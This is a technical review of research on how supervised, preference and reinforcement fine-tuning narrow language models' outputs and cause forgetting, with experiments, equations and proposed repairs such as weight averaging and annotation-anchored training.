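The strongest evidence for lost access comes from the 28 abandoned openings mentioned earlier. When given the first step, the late PPO checkpoint could still complete them 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the early checkpoint. The interval for the difference runs from −8 to +19 points, so there is no clear change in either direction.

These 28 routes are favourable cases because each had appeared in at least 5% of the model's answers at step 50. On a separate pool of 800 problems, Zhou and Li tested 276 other routes that never appeared in free samples, and the model completed only 8.7% of them from the opening. Rates were also lower on harder problems. When all problems used four numbers, rather than a mix of three and four, the late completion rate was 4.9%, still above the 1.5% at step 50 and the 1.3% expected by chance.

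The 33 lost problems are harder to interpret. The late checkpoint solved none of them in up to 2,048 further samples each, and in the original test it wrote no readable answers to them. The researchers inserted a valid opening into its failed attempts at the point where it could try again. It then solved the problem by that route in 17.6% of continuations, and by any route in 22.7%. But restarting at the same point with no opening also produced a valid solution 11.7% of the time. This suggests that the model sometimes failed because it never reached a second attempt and a readable answer, which is a different fault from avoiding a particular opening.

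Countdown is also an unusually short task, with only 6 to 10 tokens of calculation left after the opening. On 534 four-number problems, Zhou and Li supplied varying amounts of the solution and compared the two PPO checkpoints. The late checkpoint's advantage shrank as more of the calculation remained, so performance on longer tasks is also limited by how well the model carries out a solution once it has started.

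On ordinary mathematics, they gave the RLVR version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model first calculations that the base model had used but the RLVR version had not used in 64 samples. The RLVR version then reached a correct answer 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500. Unlike in Countdown, nobody can check that the model followed the alternative method to the end. It could write down the unfamiliar calculation, return to its usual method and still count as a success.

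### When most of a correct solution does not help

Yang tried a similar rescue on nine competition questions that ProRL could no longer solve, even in thousands of further attempts. Yang gave ProRL the first part of a correct solution written by its starting checkpoint and sampled 32 continuations for each question and length of partial solution.

| Tokens of the correct solution supplied | Correct continuations |
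|---|---|
| 8, 32 or 128 | 0 of 288 at each length |
| 512 | 2 of 288 (0.7%) |
| 2,048 | 6 of 256 (2.3%) |
| 4,096 | 44 of 256 (17.2%) |

The last two totals cover eight questions, probably because one solution was too short for those lengths. Even with 4,096 tokens, which Yang describes as nearly the entire solution, five questions had no successes. This result is worse than it might look, because the prefixes came from successful reasoning and could contain the plan. Having the plan in the prefix made the Countdown test almost trivial.

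Length may explain part of the difference, because a longer answer gives the model more chances to abandon the supplied line of thought. If the chance of abandoning it is 0.1% per token, the model will keep following it for 10 tokens 99% of the time, but for 3,000 tokens only 5% of the time. Reasoning models also learn to reconsider what they have written. In the olympiad problem about overlapping regions, ProRL found the correct idea by itself and then rejected it.

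The alternatives to the missing behaviour also differ. In Countdown, a wrong expression visibly misses the target, and when the model abandons one route, another often works. On the questions that Yang tested, the alternative to the correct solution is a single plausible wrong answer, and nothing in the problem shows that it is wrong. Training has made the model likely to turn towards this answer at many points in the solution, so a correct first step removes only one of several chances to go wrong.

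The difference in how the cases were selected also matters. The 28 Countdown routes were once common, while the nine questions are those left unsolved after thousands of attempts. If Zhou and Li had reported only their rarer routes, with 8.7% completion, the two studies would look more alike. No experiment has yet varied length, the presence of a tempting wrong answer and earlier frequency separately, so it is unknown how much each contributes.

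The most useful control is to give the same prefixes to the earlier checkpoint. If both checkpoints fail, the continuation was already hard before training. The results show that training damaged execution only if the earlier checkpoint does better than the later one.

### Relearning as a test of erasure

Some behaviours, such as using French, have no single first step that an evaluator can write down. The evaluator can instead train the model on the old behaviour again. If the behaviour returns much faster than a comparable model could learn it for the first time, some of what supported it must have survived.

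In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a model with 34 million parameters. They trained it first on passages in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, then on English alone. French disappeared from its output well before step 100 of the English-only training. They then resumed bilingual training from several points in that stage. When they resumed from step 100, the model's predictions of French text recovered almost immediately, but from step 1,000 onwards recovery took far longer, almost as long as for a model that had only ever seen English.

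The English-only model is an important control. It learns French faster than a randomly initialised network because the two languages share structure. If we compared the fine-tuned model only with a random network, we could mistake knowledge of that shared structure for retained French.

Luo and colleagues trained a network with 12.6 million parameters on an artificial language with known rules. The rules expand a symbol over four levels into a sequence of 16 tokens, and at each level a symbol can be expanded in six interchangeable ways. After the network had learned the full language, they trained it on text that used only three of the six expansions. It soon stopped writing the other three, but when they appeared in a text, it could still interpret them and predict what came next. It lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

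Between those two points, on three of the four levels, the network relearned the missing rules much sooner than a new network learned them. After the longest fine-tuning, this advantage remained only at the top level. At the lowest level, undoing the suppression always took longer than learning from scratch, because a new network learned the simple rules there in very few steps. Relearning also slowed down while the network's internal representations were still intact, because continued fine-tuning made the missing rules ever less likely, which left more to undo. Slow relearning therefore does not prove that the rules were erased. These relearning times come from a single run.

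The two stages depend differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each update. Updates that stop the unwanted output all move the weights in the same direction, by a total of about ηt after t steps. Random fluctuations, which degrade the underlying representations, partly cancel and move the weights by about η√t. A given change therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η for the steady updates and 1/η² for the fluctuations. Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps needed to change the output, but the representations last for four times as many steps. The measurements matched both predictions. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights also preserved the representations, while weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, could destroy them sooner.

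Prompting was a poor way to detect the surviving ability. Luo and colleagues gave the network half a sequence that used the missing rules and had it complete the rest. It usually processed the first half correctly but continued with the permitted rules. An evaluator relying on such prompts would have missed an ability that brief retraining could restore.

### Forgetting that reverses by itself

A single test can also mislead, depending on when it is run. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a small transformer facts about invented people, such as their home towns. They split the possible answers into two halves, one for people in group A and the other for people in group B. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's half. Its recall of the facts about group A collapsed, partly returned although it never saw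 those facts again, and then slowly declined.

Early in fine-tuning, the model learns that answers from one half are now likely, which shifts its internal states for all facts in the same direction. This shift causes the collapse by making group A's answers less likely, but it preserves the differences between facts. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift hinders it, and training partly reverses the shift. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the lasting decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part of the change from the model's output scores, the collapse vanished and only the slow decline remained.

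The researchers repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. Its recall of old facts recovered during training when the new facts concerned invented people with random attributes, but not when they concerned real products and their manufacturers. Most of the old facts were still in the model, however. Recall of them returned when the researchers took the total change fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix and removed its largest single component. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for repair.

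Such interventions need a check that the model has recovered the right behaviour, not just more output. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained tiny networks to stop reporting one of 16 features. One edit made the silent output active again, but the output responded more strongly to a different feature. Restoring a single bias value worked better. The output's score for ranking inputs with the feature above those without it rose from chance level, 0.505, to 0.815, where 1 is perfect. The same repair left networks at chance if their internal encoding had been free to change during suppression at the same rate as the output layer.

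All these forgetting experiments are small and artificial, and none used reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned programming models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on a single formatting style, and saw the two stages only in some cases. The studies show that a model can stop starting a behaviour it can still perform, and that long training can then delete the behaviour. They don't show how many training steps it would take for a commercial model to lose its unused abilities.

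### Repairs that need no retraining

If a model can still finish a route, some methods can make it start the route more often without retraining. Zhou and Li compared several of these methods on the late PPO checkpoint. They chose the settings on 50 problems and tested them on another 100, with 64 samples each.

| Change | Correct at one attempt | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
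| Ask for a different valid method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Force a different first operator | 28.6% | 10.4% |
| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Mix in the step-50 model's token scores during reasoning | 27.7% | 12.4% |
| Blend layers 20 to 28 with step 50 | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Take half the samples from step 50 | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Asking the model for another method barely helped, perhaps because it has to find that method through the same narrowed choice of openings. Forcing an operator also failed. This kept the number the model had already chosen, whereas the successful openings paired an operator with a number from which a solution was possible.

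Changing the temperature can help more than this table suggests. In a separate sweep of 20 settings on all 150 problems, the best result came from a temperature of 2.0 combined with *min-p* sampling, which drops any token less than 5% as likely as the most likely one. With 320 samples per problem, coverage rose from 10.8% to 19.4%, and the share of problems solved within 64 attempts rose from 37.7% to 46.7%. Accuracy at one attempt fell from 28.4% to 23.8%. Without min-p or top-p, the same temperature reduced accuracy to 0.9%. The gains with min-p are somewhat overstated because the best of the 20 settings was chosen on the same problems, and coverage was still far below the 33.7% at step 50. But higher coverage may be worth the lower accuracy in a system that can check its answers, since this method requires no earlier checkpoint.

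*Blending layers* gave the best result for a single model. The researchers averaged each weight's values at steps 50 and 275 in layers 20 to 28 and left the other layers unchanged. Coverage rose by 37% in relative terms. The apparent gain in accuracy could be due to chance, since its interval runs from −0.9 to +6.5 points, but there was no sign of a substantial loss. The blended model takes no more compute to run than the original.

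*Splitting samples between checkpoints* nearly doubled coverage. Its accuracy of 16.1% is roughly the average of the two checkpoints' accuracies, so it is a good choice for a system that can reject wrong answers but a bad one for a user who asks once. Zhou and Li attribute its success to reopened routes, but the early checkpoint generates its answers without the late one, so splitting should help even when the late one can no longer execute a route. It is also the most direct way to solve questions like those Yang tested, which the starting checkpoint could solve. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, by Li, Xu and colleagues, likewise draws answers from several checkpoints of a training run.

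An evaluator without old checkpoints can *divide the samples among openings*. Zhou and Li inserted each workable opening into the model's failed attempts and gave every opening the same number of continuations. For the same number of tokens, coverage on 128 problems was 7.7 points higher than with ordinary resampling. At step 50, when the model still varied its openings by itself, the method brought no gain. It relies on a solver that identifies which openings can lead to a solution. In most other tasks, a person or another model would have to propose openings, and unworkable proposals would waste samples.

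*Weight averaging* extends the blending idea to the whole model. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, studied supervised fine-tuning for reasoning, during which accuracy at one attempt rose while pass@k fell quickly. They averaged the weights of the latest checkpoint with those of an early one:

new weights = (1 − a) × early weights + a × late weights

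where a is a number between 0 and 1. This restored pass@k almost completely and also improved accuracy at one attempt. Pass@k depends on the average success probability across questions and on how widely the probabilities are spread, for the reason discussed in connection with ProRL. Averaging the weights could improve both at once, whereas a change in temperature improved one at the expense of the other.

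Dang and colleagues also found that the averaged model was a better starting point for reinforcement learning and needed less data, which is a reason to repair the model before that stage. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, a workshop paper that recommends the same remedy, reports that pass@k did not recover when reinforcement learning followed ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

These repairs mostly suit developers, because users of a finished model rarely have its earlier checkpoints. The evidence for blending selected layers comes from one small model on one game, so a developer should test several blends on separate problems before adopting one.

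| Test result | Likely explanation | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| With the opening supplied, the model finishes about as often as the earlier checkpoint | It no longer starts the route | Blend or average weights with the earlier checkpoint; if the openings are known, divide samples among them |
| With the opening supplied, it finishes much less often than the earlier checkpoint | Training has damaged execution | Take some samples from the earlier checkpoint, or retrain on complete solutions |
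| Even a long correct prefix fails, and the same wrong answer keeps returning | A wrong answer attracts the model throughout the solution | Take some samples from the earlier checkpoint and check the answers; a better opening is unlikely to be enough |
| Both checkpoints fail from the same prefix | The continuation was always hard | Teach the missing steps, or supply more of the solution |
| The behaviour returns much faster than in a model that never learned it | Training suppressed it but left much of its basis intact | Retrain briefly with old examples included |
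| The behaviour returns no faster than in that control | The model may have lost it, or suppressed it very deeply | Go back to an earlier checkpoint, or plan for full retraining |

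## Why supervised and preference training narrow outputs

A repaired model can narrow again in the next round of training, so developers need to know which parts of post-training cause this. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to match the range of its training examples, which is often small. Preference training turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability, and human raters tend to favour familiar text.

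### Early reports and a correction

In 2022 a pseudonymous writer, Janus, described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept giving almost the same answers to open-ended prompts, and blamed RLHF. Janus later corrected the post, because OpenAI had instead trained the model with SFT on answers written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored highly. The best-known early example of mode collapse therefore came from supervised training.

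Controlled studies then found that preference training also narrows outputs. Kirk and colleagues (2024) compared SFT with RLHF on summarising and following instructions. RLHF generalised better to unfamiliar inputs but produced less varied answers, both to a single prompt and across different prompts. O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) traced the narrowing of creative writing to the reward stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment, all the answers to a given question meant the same thing for 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions.

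The Think version of Olmo 3 is an exception, since nearly all of its loss of variety occurred during SFT. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the stage with the largest loss differs between model families. The mathematics of supervised and preference training helps explain why.

### Supervised training copies the range of its examples

SFT adjusts a model to make the example answers as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. Suppose that a share p(y) of the examples for some prompt give the answer y, and that the model gives y the probability π(y). The average training loss is

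−Σ p(y) ln π(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + KL(p‖π)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/π(y)). It is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Training can't change the first term on the right, so the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer exactly as often as it appears in the examples.

Maximum likelihood training does not inherently favour common answers. If half the examples use one opening and half use another, a perfectly fitted model will use each half the time. But if a base model can open a story in fifty ways and the examples use only five, a perfect fit removes the other forty-five. Developers often generate their examples with another model, which may have a narrow range. The examples for Olmo 3 Think came from two such models, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute its early loss of variety to the similarity of those models'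 answers.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested this account directly in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They drew three training sets of about 200,000 stories each from a collection of two million synthetic short stories with labelled topics. The sets covered 5, 14 and 48 topics, in equal proportions within each set. They fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on each set and used a second model to label the topics of the stories it then wrote. Training on a wider variety of topics led to a wider variety in the output, and a similar test with narrators' personas gave the same result. The amount of training can't explain the difference, because the sets were the same size.

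### Larger models and more examples

If narrow training examples reduce the variety of a model's outputs, larger models should lose more variety because they fit their training data more closely.

Springer and colleagues looked for this in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They asked for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured the entropy of eight features, including the main character's name, the location and the genre. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but in the released instruction-tuned versions variety fell with size. NoveltyBench, a 2025 test of whether models can give several distinct answers, had first reported this reversal. Asking an instruction-tuned model to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one reply, made its stories more varied, but still less varied than the base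 model's. For Llama, asking for several stories at once also stopped variety from falling as model size increased.

These released models had gone through both SFT and preference training, so the comparison can't show that SFT alone caused the decline. Springer and colleagues also trained smaller models using only SFT after pretraining.

| Parameters | Story variety, base model | After SFT | Loss |
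|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 1.38 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 1.83 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 1.68 |

Here the two larger models lost more variety than the smallest, but variety after SFT did not fall steadily with size. The evidence that larger post-trained models produce less varied outputs comes mainly from the released model families.

Training on more SFT examples also led to less varied stories in the researchers' own runs. Across different settings and training lengths, the models that best predicted held-out fine-tuning answers wrote the least varied stories. If the extra examples come from the same narrow source, they mainly teach the model to match that source's narrow range. Examples from broader sources can increase variety, as they seem to have done in Olmo 3 Instruct.

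### The lighthouse keeper called Elias

Maximum likelihood does not easily explain some of the most recognisable habits of current models. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story, with no further instructions. Of the 20,000 stories, 51% mentioned a lighthouse, 26.5% mentioned a character called Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, such as "Elara", "keeper" and "clockmaker".

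The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its Olmo 3 model, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, compared with 2.7 in a collection of contemporary novels and 52.7 in the fiction among Olmo 3's post-training data. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words. A model that copied the overall proportions would write about lighthouses far less often.

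However, SFT fits the answers given the prompt, so overall proportions are not quite the right comparison. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction, often about named cartoon or video-game characters, and someone who types only "Write a story" has not asked for that. The lighthouse stories did cluster among generic fiction, which supports this explanation, but they did not dominate any topic that Hamilton and Mimno identified.

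The later training stages are the other possible cause. The 11 words appeared in 3.0% of the SFT stories, 8.0% of the preferred stories in the DPO data and 10.9% of the stories in the reinforcement learning data. These shares are still small, so they could produce the observed habit only if training amplified a modest advantage, which training on rewards can do.

### What reward training with a KL penalty aims for

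In RLHF, developers usually maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Let q(y) be the reference model's probability for the answer y, r(y) the reward and β the weight of the penalty. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖q)

To find the distribution that maximises it, define

π*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/q(y)) + β ln Z. If we put this into the objective, the terms containing q cancel and leave

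J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. Perfect training would multiply every answer's original probability by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescale.

For any two answers a and b, the scaling constant cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = q(a)/q(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

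Suppose a question has two valid answers, A and B, and every wrong answer earns 0. If A and B earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. If A earns 1 more than B and β is 0.1, the ratio of A's probability to B's grows by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000.

| | Reference model | Optimum if A and B both earn 1 | Optimum if A earns 1 and B earns 0.5 |
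|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 90.0% | 99.9% |
| B | 1% | 10.0% | 0.07% |
| Wrong answers | 90% | 0.04% | 0.05% |

In the middle column, B is still nine times rarer than A but ten times more common than before, because it gains some of the probability taken from the errors. With a simple right-or-wrong reward, the optimum never makes a correct answer less likely than it was in the reference model. When RLVR loses rare solutions, the cause must therefore be how training approaches the optimum or fails to approach it. Some runs have no such optimum, including Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, which used no KL penalty.

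The last column is closer to RLHF, where a reward model gives nearly every answer a different score. B is a valid answer, but its lower score has made it about 13 times rarer than it was. Much smaller gaps can have the same effect if β is small. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) call 0.001 a common value for β in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers that were initially equally likely makes one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

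A rare answer with a higher reward becomes more likely than a common one with a lower reward only if β is small enough. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a common answer earned a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one earned 1. The formula predicted that the two would be equally likely at β = 0.132, and the preferred answer switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. A developer who lowers β to reach better answers therefore gets a mixture of the two only over a narrow range of β. Just below that range, the originally common answer is as rare as the other one used to be.

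### Forward or reverse KL

Many researchers attribute this narrowing to the direction of the KL divergence. *Reverse* KL, the usual choice, averages over the trained model's own answers and is thought to concentrate the model on one good region at the expense of the rest. *Forward* KL averages over the reference distribution's answers and is thought to make the model cover all of them.

The reputation comes from problems where the fitted distribution is too simple for its target. If we fit a single bell curve to data with two humps, minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one hump, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a flexible model can match both humps, and that same fit brings both divergences to zero.

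Reversing the penalty also changes the target. With a forward penalty, the optimum is

π*(y) = β q(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. In the example with two valid answers that both earn 1, β = 0.1 now gives A 82%, B 9% and the errors 9%. B is still nine times rarer than A, exactly as under the reverse penalty, and more errors survive. If B earns 0.5, it falls to 0.2%. The fall is less severe than under the reverse penalty, but B is still five times rarer than in the reference model.

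GX-Chen and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up writing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Their theory explains why 2 did not catch up with 1. But when the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless the base model almost never wrote 2, these runs narrowed the output more than the objective required.

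*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards mode collapse to maximising average reward, and a KL penalty only counteracts that pressure. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) calls the divergence a neglected key to preventing diversity collapse under RLVR. This can be true even if GX-Chen and colleagues are right about the optimum, because developers usually stop training long before reaching it, and the direction of the penalty may affect what the model loses on the way. But switching to forward KL will not by itself make a rare valid answer as likely as a common one.

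### DPO can raise answers that nobody chose

DPO has the same optimum as RLHF. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* calls the formula for π* its starting point. The usual model of human judgement says that the chance of a rater preferring answer a to answer b depends on the reward gap r(a) − r(b). DPO replaces each reward with β ln(π(y)/q(y)) + β ln Z. The unknown Z cancels in the subtraction, so no separate reward model is necessary. Training then increases

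β [ln(π(a)/q(a)) − ln(π(b)/q(b))]

for each pair in which raters preferred a.

In practice, DPO inherits this only imperfectly. If the data contain a pair of answers once, with a preferred to b, the loss keeps falling as b's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. The loss also depends only on the relative probability of the two answers. Suppose a model gives the preferred answer a probability of 40% and the rejected one 20%, and training changes these to 20% and 1%. The loss has fallen, because the preferred answer is now twenty times as likely as the rejected one instead of twice. But the preferred answer has lost half its probability, and the share of all other answers has grown from 40% to 79%.

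*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. The paper produced it using one prompt and one-word answers. When a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, while the probability of "Yes" rose. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. This fall was harmless because the probability moved to variants such as "yes".

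The cause is how a model scores words. It represents its current state and each word as lists of numbers, and it scores a word by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. DPO pushes the state in the direction of the preferred word minus the rejected one. Suppose each word has two numbers, the first for negative meaning and the second for brevity, with "No" at (2, 1), "Never" at (3, −1) and "Yes" at (−2, 1). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the direction is (−1, 2). A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by 0, "Never" by −5 and "Yes" by +4. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" gains the most because the subtraction removes the negative meaning that the two trained words share.

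With longer answers, the effect can reduce a behaviour that developers are trying to strengthen. When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The risk was highest for pairs whose two answers had similar internal representations. Leaving those pairs out prevented the damage better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

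DPO does not always narrow a model's outputs. Karouzos and colleagues found that it slightly increased the variety of Olmo 3 Think's outputs on three mathematics and programming tasks. The model had already lost most of its variety during SFT.

### Raters favour the familiar, and majorities win

The formulas so far take the reward as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the judgements behind it are themselves a cause of mode collapse, because people like text that is easy to process and resembles what they have seen before. They call this *typicality bias* and model the reward as

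r(y) = true quality + α ln q(y)

where q(y) is the base model's probability for the answer, a stand-in for how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias.

The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score, but raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5. However, equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation. If typical answers are also clearer, some of the apparent bias is a reasonable preference for better writing.

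Putting this reward into the optimum gives, for answers of equal true quality,

π*(y) ∝ q(y)^(1 + α/β)

Any positive α makes common answers more common. This is like lowering the temperature, except that it acts on whole answers and training builds it into the model. If α were twice β, the exponent would be 3. Two equally good jokes with probabilities in the ratio 9 to 1 would end up at 729 to 1. (The estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 can't go into the exponent directly, because the researchers fitted them to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.)

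If raters judged A and B equally good, the optimum would keep the reference model's ratio between them. A slight preference for familiar answers breaks the tie in favour of the one that was already more likely. This helps to explain why collapse is so visible in jokes and stories, where many answers are about equally good.

Preference training can also nearly eliminate an answer that many raters prefer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, 40% prefer B, and the reference model gives both the same probability. The reward gap that best fits these votes is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 1, the optimal policy reproduces the 60–40 split. At β = 0.1, it raises the odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, so A gets 98% of the probability even though the reward model fits the votes perfectly.

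Xiao and colleagues (2024) call this *preference collapse*. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) conclude that no single reward can represent raters with different tastes. As Karouzos and colleagues summarise the finding, training on a single reward can give the majority near-total dominance. Collecting more judgements solves neither problem, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out, because it only measures the raters' common preference more precisely.

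### The chat template

Chat models receive each request inside a *template*, a fixed set of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Yun and colleagues (2025) found that these templates contribute to diversity collapse.

Maximum likelihood training can teach a model to answer narrowly specifically after the chat template's markers, because they surround every fine-tuning example and almost no pretraining text. Some of the base model's range might then survive outside the template. A developer can check by giving the model the same request as plain text to continue, although this may also bring back the base model's unreliability. The template could also explain part of the gap that Springer and colleagues measured, since their base models continued an opening phrase while the chat models answered a request.

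### Similarity within and between models

After all this training, a model's output probability can be concentrated almost entirely on one answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts for which every option should be equally likely, yet more than 94% of calls returned the same option. In some cases, that option's score was more than 14 nats higher, giving it odds of about 1.2 million to one, and no available temperature setting could close the gap.

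Models from different companies also often give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests with no single right answer, most of them for creative writing or ideas. They tested more than 70 models, according to the University of Washington. Each model tended to repeat itself, and different models often gave strikingly similar answers. *The Hivemind of Language Models*, a blog post about the study, reports an average similarity of 0.82 between DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max, on a scale where 1 means identical. It also reports that 81% of a model's response pairs still had a similarity above 0.7 when sampled at a temperature of 2 with min-p.

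Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgements, 25 for each item. Reward models and language-model judges matched human ratings less well where people's tastes differed, even when the answers were similar in overall quality. These are the cases where a single reward is most likely to give different scores to answers whose ranking is a matter of taste.

Similar outputs across companies' models could come from pretraining, since the companies pretrain on much of the same web text. The lighthouse stories are better evidence that post-training is a cause, because the names Elias and Elara are rare in novels and web pages, yet four developers' models share them. Hamilton and Mimno think the models probably learned from the same preference data. Only Olmo's data are public, so nobody outside the other three companies can check this.

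Fine-tuning does not always leave a model too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compared outputs with a target distribution and found that they were sometimes more varied than the target, depending on the model and the data. Training such a model for more variety would move it further from the target.

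## Restoring variety where many answers are valid

If narrow examples and small differences in reward have made a model's stories, advice or opinions too similar, developers can change the examples or the training objective. Users can ask for several answers at once, which is easy and often helps. The best training methods have restored much of the lost variety without an obvious loss of quality, though mostly in models with up to 8 billion parameters. In long conversations between models, no method researchers have tried has worked reliably.

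### Broader examples

Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety to take their fine-tuning examples from several teacher models with different training, rather than from only one or two. They infer this from Olmo 3, whose Instruct version regained some variety when trained on examples from more sources. They did not test it directly, for instance by training identical models on examples from two teachers and from ten. The extra sources they name are GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, all from one company, so the comparison gives little idea of how much teachers with more distinct training would help.

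Using more teachers may also delay the narrowing without preventing it. Instruct was trained on broader examples than Think but ended up no more varied. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affect when variety disappears more than how much remains at the end, so the later training stages probably need to change too.

For opinions, developers sometimes have a target, such as the answers to a survey. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by the *collision probability*, the chance that two answers to the same prompt are the same. If 50%, 30% and 20% of respondents choose three options, two random respondents agree 38% of the time, so the target collision probability is 0.38. A model that always picks the first option has a collision probability of 1, giving a ratio to the target of 2.6. Fine-tuning on enough examples from the target population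 brought the median ratio close to 1 for all four models in the study on all three surveys.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can restore variety when the examples have the right variety. But the ratio measures only how concentrated the answers are. A model that gave the three options 20%, 30% and 50% of the time would also score exactly 1. Developers therefore also need to compare each answer's share with its target, but they have no target shares for most stories and advice.

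### Separating the subject from the writing

Springer and colleagues propose *annotation-anchored training*, which tries to teach a model to write better without changing what it chooses to write about. Let z be a short list of tags describing an answer's content, such as its topic, location and characters. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is then

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over all possible lists of tags. R is the probability of choosing the tags, and Q is the probability of writing the answer once the model has chosen them. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes both. Springer and colleagues want to change Q and keep R as it was after pretraining. Their method has three steps.

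1. Before pretraining, another language model reads each passage of the training text and writes tags for it, such as "topic: family relationships" and "action: departure". The new model trains on the tags followed by the passage, so it learns to predict both.
2. For fine-tuning, the same annotator tags every example answer. The model sees the prompt, the tags and the answer, but only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. Training therefore doesn't directly push the model towards the subjects in the examples.
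3. In use, the model first writes its own tags and then an answer that fits them. Software can remove the tags before the user sees the answer.

When asked for a story beginning "Once upon a time", an ordinary fine-tuned model wrote about a young girl named Alice. In one case, the annotated model first wrote "location: Baghdad" and "entity: Mir Hussein", then a story with a character of that name.

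The researchers trained models of three sizes and measured the same story features as in their earlier comparison.

| Parameters | Variety lost under ordinary SFT | Variety lost with annotations | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.38 | 0.37 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 1.83 | 0.80 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 1.68 | 0.26 | 85% |

Springer and colleagues emphasise the largest model, where the loss was about six times smaller. The size of the benefit also depends on which model measures the variety. Because the same Qwen model wrote the tags, measured the variety and rated the quality, they repeated the variety measurement with GPT-5.4. The annotated 2.5-billion-parameter model was still more varied, but at a temperature of 1 its advantage was half as large as when Qwen measured it.

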